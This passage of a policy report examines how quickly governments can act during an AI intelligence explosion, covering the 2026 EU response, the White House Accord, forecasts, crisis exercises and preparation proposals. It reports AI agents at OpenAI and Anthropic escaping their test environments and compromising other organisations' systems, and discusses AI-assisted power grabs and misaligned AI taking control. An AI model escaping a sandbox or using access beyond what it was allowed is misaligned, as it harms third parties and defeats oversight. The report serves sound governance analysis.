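The postponement took about eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and The National Law Review reported that it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. EU lawmakers can therefore change an AI law in well under a year, at least when the change gives companies more time and the deadline is known in advance.

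### AI agents that left their test environments, 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and gained access to other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and announced three more incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

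The companies were slow to notice. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, about three months before it disclosed them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that people at OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before its breach. AI could have saved a lot of time, because it can read test records far faster than people. Once Anthropic's staff had a reason to look, the company found and announced its incidents within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure.

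The Commission gained its enforcement powers twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. By 26 August it had sent questions about safety and training to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). This was its first regulatory move under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Those requests became public in mid-October, twelve weeks after the disclosure.

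In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. They would therefore open about five months or more after the disclosure, and any fine would come later.

Part of the delay comes from the European Commission's preference for technical discussions with companies, which it describes as its "first tool of choice" for judging whether they comply. Its staff is also small. In July the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had asked for 38 more staff, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AI could make up for some of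 this shortage by reading and comparing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the Commission fined a company on this basis, a court would probably have to decide, which could take years.

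The response might still have been much slower if the incidents had happened a year earlier, when the Commission had no power to investigate or fine anyone. Lawmakers had argued over these powers before anyone knew of a case like this, so in 2026 officials only had to decide how to use them.

### The White House Accord, 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on AI safety. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

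The accord contained no deadlines. A government task force adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it agreed on dates with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

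If they keep to these dates, the first steps will come three months after the signing and the rest after four. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that says one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", the same problem the Commission was investigating. The companies' minimum standards would be in place about six months after OpenAI's disclosure, possibly before the Commission finished its investigation.

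The accord moved faster than the AI Act mainly because it required less and involved fewer parties. Six companies and one administration had to agree, no legislature voted, and nobody faces a fine. It also measures progress by steps that companies can complete quickly. A company meets the December deadline by hiring an auditor, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.

AI would have made little difference to the timetable. The commitments are short, and 65 of the 93 days before the first deadline had passed by the time the parties agreed on dates. AI could help more with the audits by searching test records and company logs, though the auditor would still need the company's permission to see them.

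### How typical these cases are

Five cases are too few to support an average, and all of them are prominent. People still study the missile crisis because it nearly led to nuclear war but didn't, and that outcome makes careful deliberation look good. Deliberation would look bad in a crisis where leaders hesitated too long. The cases also mix emergencies with routine lawmaking. In 1962 one president could decide after hearing from about a dozen advisers, while the AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most of the 27 member governments.

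The durations also depend on when counting starts and stops. The vaccine took eleven months counting from the genetic sequence, or three weeks counting from the application. The two cases from 2026 are unfinished, so their durations are minimums.

Larger samples confirm that ordinary rulemaking takes years. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 federal rules. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012, it examined 58 major US workplace safety standards completed since 1981. These took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

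The AI Act took longer than a typical EU law. The European Parliament calculated that laws agreed at first reading, the usual route, took about 18 months on average between 2014 and 2019. The AI Act was also agreed at first reading, but it took about twice as long.

Treaties vary even more in how long they take. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention that obliges them to warn each other about nuclear accidents. They adopted it in September, and it entered into force in October, six months after the accident. The convention banning chemical weapons entered into force in 1997, 17 years after a working group in Geneva began discussing it. A duty to send a warning is a small burden on governments, whereas the chemical weapons ban required them to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors.

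These wide ranges suggest that most of the delay is not fixed. The same institutions have acted in months when the danger was obvious and the measure was modest. But the averages exclude proposals that agencies abandoned, so they make institutions look more effective than they are.

### What would fit inside each type of explosion

The table compares these durations with the main delay in each type of explosion: roughly three months to train a leading model, a year to double the stock of AI chips, and one to three years (the table uses two) to build a factory. The last three columns show how many times the slowest loop would run during each process.

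| Process | Time taken | Software (3 months a round) | AI-technology (12 months a round) | Full-stack (24 months a round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, from briefing to settlement | 13 days | 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Vaccine, from application to authorisation | 3 weeks | 0.2 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| White House Accord, from signing to first deadlines | 3 months | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Agent incidents, from disclosure to early December | 4.5 months | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
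| Nuclear accident convention, from accident to entry into force | 6 months | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Vaccine, from genetic sequence to authorisation | 11 months | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average EU law agreed at first reading | 18 months | 6 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 13 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Average of 16 US federal rules | 4 years | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 63 months | 21 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

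Within one round of a software explosion, governments could make an emergency decision, use an existing procedure or obtain voluntary promises from a few companies, but they could not pass an ordinary law. A second round would also begin before the regulator responding to the agent incidents had opened a formal investigation.

In an AI-technology explosion, where a round lasts a year, institutions could also negotiate a simple treaty or make a limited change to an existing law within one round, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The EU could pass an average law within one round only in a full-stack explosion. A law as contested as the AI Act would take too long even then, because the Act took 39 months and a company could plan and build a chip factory in less time.

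A process that takes longer than one round can still be useful, since an explosion could run for many rounds. In the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, AI progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. An EU law proposed on the day of full automation, and taking the average time to adopt, would be adopted about a month after progress reached that speed. A regulator could do better by using powers it already had, but only if it started early. If it learned of an incident a year after full automation and moved at the Commission's 2026 pace, the speed of progress would more than triple before it opened a formal investigation.

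The table also understates the difficulty of keeping pace in one way, because the rounds of improvement would get shorter as an explosion continued. Some improvements to a finished model already take only days, less time than Kennedy's advisers spent deciding on a blockade.

Slow institutions could also delay a full-stack explosion itself, because a chip factory needs land, a power connection and usually several permits. But a company that already has its chips and electricity can usually start training its next model without waiting for approval.

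## Forecasts, surveys, exercises and experiments on decision-makers

Informed people disagree about how long governments have to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to around 2050, partly because they predict different events. A government that needs four years to write a rule can still be ready if the explosion is 25 years away.

### What the forecasters were asked

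The forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios of AI development. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, predicted that AI would probably overtake the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the US public. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. In an earlier pilot study with the Forecasting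 Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about acceleration itself.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
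| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | A commercial AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
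| METR | August 2025 | In some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) |

Only METR's question is about the pace of progress. The others are about what AI can do, and an AI system that could do all AI research would not necessarily start an intelligence explosion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is also much harder to reach than automated AI research. A system that did brilliant AI research but poor legal work would not count, nor would one that its developer kept for itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for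 internal use. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2028 and the institute's milestone in 2045 without contradiction.

The 2050 date assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of reaching it by 2050 is therefore about 40%. Even on this slower forecast, the chance of reaching it by 2039, about 13 years from now, is about 20%. By comparison, the EU will have needed more than seven years to bring all of its AI Act into effect.

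### How the 2027 forecast came about

The AI Futures Project had expected slower progress until METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

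They then estimated a new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of independence gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. Among the simulations from their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

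The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data about one company and METR's estimate had a wide margin of error. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and asked readers to point out mistakes, but thought any were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

Their forecasts had already changed earlier in the year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone was the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress,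 then gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. An official who had planned around that date would have lost about a year of preparation time by November.

### Who has forecast well so far

The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace implied by the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025. With data up to July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

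Most other forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey that included forecasts of AI scores on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the scores.

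The institute's 2026 survey had a similar problem. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd found that he had also underestimated progress, though he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030.

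This record is a reason to give less weight to the late dates. But it covers a short period and mostly concerns what AI systems can do. A forecaster who underestimates test scores may still be right that the wider effects will take decades.

### Why informed people disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs.

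One obstacle was coming up with research ideas, which many participants expected AI to find harder than running experiments. A doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Even experts struggle to tell them apart, and AI models tend to learn what is typical in their training data rather than what is exceptional.

The researchers also worked in very different surroundings. Those at companies had seen earlier objections to AI progress proved wrong, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That risk could bias academics. Company researchers could also be biased, because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies want to impress investors.

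The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some participants recommended others. Still, participants in 17 of the interviews raised the fear that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, so the concern about decision speed extends beyond the people who write papers about it.

Anthropic's survey suggests that personal experience also affects what people expect of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the company's staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

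The two groups reasoned similarly about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. PyTorchKR reports that when the researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, median US economic growth for 2030 was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public. The staff's figure is higher mainly because staff expect AI to save more time.

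METR's pilot study looked for evidence that would settle the disagreement. It asked forecasters to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Superforecasters then raised their estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, which closed most of the gap with the experts, whose estimate barely moved from 20%.

Superforecasters and experts remained far apart on what an acceleration would do to the world. The study asked about four extreme outcomes, including the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median superforecaster gave each outcome less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%. The gap remained even when participants supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. Superforecasters thought that physical barriers and human intervention would limit the effects. The study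 had only 18 participants, so the exact figures mean little. But government officials who agreed that AI progress had accelerated might likewise disagree completely about whether to prepare for an upheaval.

### What officials expect

None of these surveys treated legislators or officials as a separate group. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI, and a majority supported federal oversight. But the survey was about AI in general, and local officials would probably have little say in a national response to an intelligence explosion.

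There is some indirect evidence about national politicians. A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that academics seemed "less clued in" about self-improving AI than many politicians, but this was one person's impression. The White House Accord of 2026 suggests that senior US officials take some risks from AI seriously, but it does not show how fast they expect AI to improve.

### Crisis exercises

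Exercises can show how people in and around government might act if they had to take the possibility seriously. The research organisation RAND has run a large series called *Infinite Potential*. According to Girven, it held 52 two-hour sessions over a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. About 13 people played in each session on average, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND designed the sessions to imitate a meeting of the Principals Committee, where senior US national security officials agree on advice for the president, with a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor.

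RAND ran the "Two Moonshots" scenario six times. In it, China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 12 months. An American company then says it has already succeeded and asks the government for immediate help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and that the more aggressive options meant cutting short the normal process of government. Players also needed a credible way to check the company's claim, since everything else depended on whether it was true.

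Other exercises exposed similar weaknesses. In a scenario about AI agents that escape control, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players thought a successful response required capabilities and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, used a scenario about biological threats to draw up a list of capabilities, including better early warning. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the simulated crisis, and that governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them. The EU's AI Office had the same problem getting information in 2026, when it investigated the escaped agents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

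RAND's two-hour sessions compress time only slightly, because a real emergency meeting might last as long. Other games fit years of AI development into a few hours. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games. Races between the teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

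The AI Futures Project runs an exercise for people from universities, technology and public policy, based on its scenarios, according to the wiki article *AI Futures Project*. Players take roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company or the AI systems themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on earlier wargames when they wrote *AI 2027*, so a later game that unfolds like the scenario is not independent evidence for it.

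Games are weak evidence of what officials would do. Players risk neither their careers nor anyone's life, and people who give up an afternoon for an AI exercise probably worry about AI more than most officials do. The designers decide how fast events move and what the players know. RAND's players finish once they have agreed on advice, so they never have to get a law passed or persuade an ally. With 52 sessions spread over nine scenarios, it would be hard to say what a typical group does in any one scenario.

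Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are better suited to preparedness. If six different groups all need a way to check a company's claims, governments probably lack one, regardless of what they would decide once they had it. RAND also hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To measure this reliably, it could randomly assign groups to shorter or longer deadlines for the same crisis.

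### Experiments on time pressure

Psychologists and economists have studied time pressure experimentally, but on much smaller decisions than an intelligence explosion would involve. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988) reports experiments in which people chose between gambles, sometimes within 15 or 25 seconds. With 25 seconds, people mostly worked faster and were slightly more selective about the information they looked at. With 15, they also changed their method, comparing the gambles on a few important features instead of evaluating each one fully. In the paper's simulations, a simple rule often did better than a thorough one that ran out of time. Decision-makers who know in advance which facts matter most may therefore lose less from a short deadline.

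Some decisions also take longer than they need to. *Time is money* (Kocher and Sutter, 2006) studied a game in which each player tries to guess a number close to a fraction of the group's average guess. Players earned less under high time pressure. But when their pay also depended on speed, they decided faster without making worse choices.

These experiments lasted seconds or minutes and had no lasting consequences. A cabinet has days or weeks and spends much of that time gathering facts and winning support rather than choosing between options. The experiments make it plausible that tighter deadlines would harm a cabinet's decisions, but we can't use them to estimate how much.

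### Whether AI help makes decisions faster or better

AI can make people's work faster and better, but not on every task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some of 758 management consultants access to OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem to be beyond the model's abilities, which required consultants to combine financial data with interview notes. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

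GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models would probably do much better on that problem. Officials are still at risk because they may not know which of their own problems are beyond the current model, particularly during an intelligence explosion, when both the problems and the models would be new.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could help groups reach agreement. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on political questions. An AI system drafted statements intended to win the whole group's support, then revised them after members criticised them. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

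A system like this could help with deliberation, one of the stages that seemed hardest to speed up. But the study was mainly about agreement rather than speed, and the participants could not put their conclusions into effect. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on who will bear the cost of a policy. Unlike most of the participants, rival governments would have reasons to hide their real positions.

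In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 58% of experts thought that AI would make people in the United States better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37% expected people to get better and 39% expected them to get worse.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company wrote more code and processed more contracts per person, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they began building tools to monitor the agents. A minister's office could run into the same limit. If officials insisted on reading all the extra analysis, they might make better decisions with AI but not much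 faster.

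## Proposals for preparing decision-makers in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that although some problems can wait for aligned superintelligence, others can't. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and it is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims people intended. Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only preparation that matters. They reason that an aligned superintelligence can solve the problems that come later, while a badly misaligned one will take control and make all other preparation useless.

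### When preparation can wait

They give searching for new drugs by hand as an example of work that can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, extra searching now helps only patients who need a drug before the AI arrives. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology or technology that reshapes what people want, because both would probably come late in an intelligence explosion, though they would still like a few people to become experts in each.

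Other problems would arrive before AI could solve them. A president or the head of an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to seize power. That person would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to reverse the takeover. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power by itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power.

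People could postpone some problems instead. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send spacecraft to settle other star systems for now, which would leave time to work out fair rules with the help of better AI.

Some opportunities to act also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last important space treaty has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so rules made now could still apply during an intelligence explosion. Treaties and new institutions take years to set up, but in the worked example based on Chan and colleagues' figures, AI progress became ten times as fast in about 17 months. Elected leaders serve for years, so those in office at the start of such a speed-up might still be there at the end. Computer scientists can influence AI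 companies by refusing to work for them, but they would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs.

Rivals may also find it easier to make a deal before they know who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it reached superintelligence first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because ending up with nothing would be so much worse. But the winner would no longer have a reason to share, and the loser could not enforce the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very hard. A country that became confident of winning would also lose interest in the deal well before the race ended.

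Early work can change who gets good AI advice and when. If a health ministry organises its data now, developers could train a useful adviser for it a few months sooner, and that time might be a large part of an intelligence explosion. Developers are also choosing how AI advisers behave, including whether the advisers flatter politicians or challenge mistaken beliefs. Companies and governments will decide whether superintelligent advice goes only to a few leaders or also to the public.

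Another problem with the objection is that alignment and other preparation overlap. If governments can see what is happening inside AI companies and slow it down, developers have more time to notice and correct a misaligned system. These measures could therefore help prevent the alignment failure that would supposedly make them useless.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of this preparation would have few downsides if an intelligence explosion never happened. That is true of plans and training, but slowing AI down would delay new medicines and other benefits even if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

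Chan and colleagues give policymakers three priorities:

- find out how far companies have automated AI research
- develop ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion
- prepare society to adapt to its effects

### Reporting on automated AI research

Companies use their newest AI systems internally first, so AI could take over most of a company's research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report a standard set of figures to governments and independent auditors.

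To judge how likely an explosion is, governments would need to know how each company divides its research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Economists currently have to guess this split when they estimate the returns to research effort. To notice an explosion starting, governments would need to know how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving. Reports should also cover how each company supervises its internal AI systems, who decides whether to use them more widely, and what has gone wrong.

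Governments could also place auditors or supervisors inside the companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants.

Existing law covers only part of this. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also assess the catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send the state summaries, normally every three months. In a software explosion, a company could train a new leading model between summaries.

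New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office to oversee developers. The act's requirements are due to take effect in January 2027.

Neither law requires a company to report how much of its research AI does or how quickly its algorithms are improving. Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover automated research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. The White House Accord does not fill the gap because, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it names no public authority to receive reports.

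A reporting law would be cheaper than most of the other measures, because the leading companies already collect much of the data. The main difficulty is that the most informative figures can also help competitors, which is why Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's public assessment. Companies could report confidentially, but the government would then have to protect the data from spies and employ people who could interpret it. Companies might also try to improve the reported figures without changing anything important. For example, they could easily raise or lower the share of code that AI writes.

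### Trigger points

If each advance in AI looks modest, officials may never agree that something serious is happening. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing beforehand on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Their example is the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers.

Anthropic's figures show how hard this would be to apply. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That is well past the halfway mark, but in August, AI completed only 26% of the company's research and development work with just high-level human supervision.

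A trigger based on the speed of progress would also be hard to apply. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but the estimate was so uncertain that a government using a doubling as its trigger couldn't have known whether the company had reached it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely.

Governments could reduce the harm from false alarms by using several indicators and starting with a mild response. For instance, a company might have to admit more inspectors at a low threshold, and limit its research only at a much higher one.

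The trigger also has to come early enough for a government to respond. In the worked example, the pace of progress goes from twice its starting level to ten times in under eight months. In that time, a government could use powers it already had, but it probably couldn't pass a law to create new ones. So the legal authority to respond needs to be in place before anyone reaches the trigger.

### Emergency plans

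Governments may have to deal with several AI emergencies at once. In October 2026, AI systems found serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on, and people hurried to repair them in what some called "Black October". Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, expects other urgent problems to follow and overlap, and expects governments to make much of their AI policy while dealing with them (*The Silent Consensus*, 2026).

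Chan and colleagues recommend plans for several kinds of emergency, including mass unemployment, international instability and a loss of control over AI. A useful plan would specify who decides, what information they need and which legal powers they can use. The US Food and Drug Administration was able to authorise a COVID vaccine within weeks of the application because Congress had created the procedure 16 years earlier.

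Governments also need plans in case their own AI systems fail. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) recommends keeping backup systems and staff who can take over the work. She also proposes standby teams of AI experts who would join the government at short notice. US agencies can already borrow staff from universities and some other organisations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

These teams might not save much time if the government were not prepared for them. The experts might need security clearances, and officials would still have to approve any plan or software the teams brought. Governments could save time by vetting the experts and approving the plans and software beforehand, and by having the teams practise with the agencies that would call on them.

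More fundamentally, governments may plan for the wrong emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that decision-makers in 1925 could not have predicted the challenges of the next hundred years in any detail. They favour measures that would help in many situations, such as better forecasting and advice. Governments are also tempted to keep using emergency powers after the emergency, so a plan should specify when those powers expire and who can end them sooner.

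### AI tools for officials

Government staff who work on sensitive matters often can't use AI systems that are available to everyone else. Vaintrob argues that the US government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. Agencies have too few technical staff, outdated computer systems and complicated rules for buying software. Officials also have little reason to experiment, because they may be blamed for a failure and gain little from a success. An agency that always uses year-old AI will fall further behind if AI progress speeds up.

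Delay can also make later adoption more dangerous. An agency that avoids AI for years may suddenly have to use it in a crisis, with no experience and little time for testing. Vaintrob thinks agencies should adopt AI gradually, starting with low-risk uses, so they can learn from mistakes. She proposes letting one agency rely on another's approval of an AI system, introducing standard contracts and building secure places to test new tools. She also proposes automating safety checks where possible, because people under pressure tend to drop safeguards that take a lot of work.

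Use of AI in the US government has since grown. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and about five times as many as in 2023. Some of the increase came from clearer reporting instructions. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of the uses, and nearly 60% of those with a known status were still trials or not yet in operation.

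Safeguards have not kept up. Agencies had not provided all the required information about managing risks for more than 85% of the high-impact AI systems already in operation. Simply telling agencies to adopt AI faster could therefore lead to the careless adoption Vaintrob warned about.

Government AI could also be used to abuse power. Officials sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders, but Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that once AI has replaced them, nobody may be left to do so. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what a government's AI should do if the president gives an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be of a violation before it refuses.

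Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to obey the law and publishing key information about how it is meant to behave. They also suggest buying AI tools that help the branches of government check each other, because an executive with excellent AI could otherwise outmanoeuvre a legislature and courts that had none. They would give citizens and civil society access to AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses.

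### Training and hiring

Officials who can't tell good AI advice from bad will get little use from better tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend training government staff to use AI now and developing AI tutors for politicians. They also suggest raising salaries for experts and changing hiring procedures that reject skilled people for lacking formal qualifications.

The US government has tried to recruit people with AI skills, without lasting success. Brookings found that federal job advertisements asking for these skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, but that the government posted only 160 for full-time roles between the start of 2025 and Brookings's April 2026 report. Cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 may also have removed many recently hired specialists, because new employees are easier to dismiss. A newer programme, the US Tech Force, brings people in for two years.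 That can fill gaps quickly, but the government loses their experience when they leave.

Budgets cause a further delay because federal agencies start planning their spending about a year and a half before the financial year begins. In the worked example, an agency that asked for more AI staff on the day AI took over all AI research would get the money at around the time progress became ten times as fast. Flexible funds can shorten the wait, but applicants to the main US fund have complained about the paperwork.

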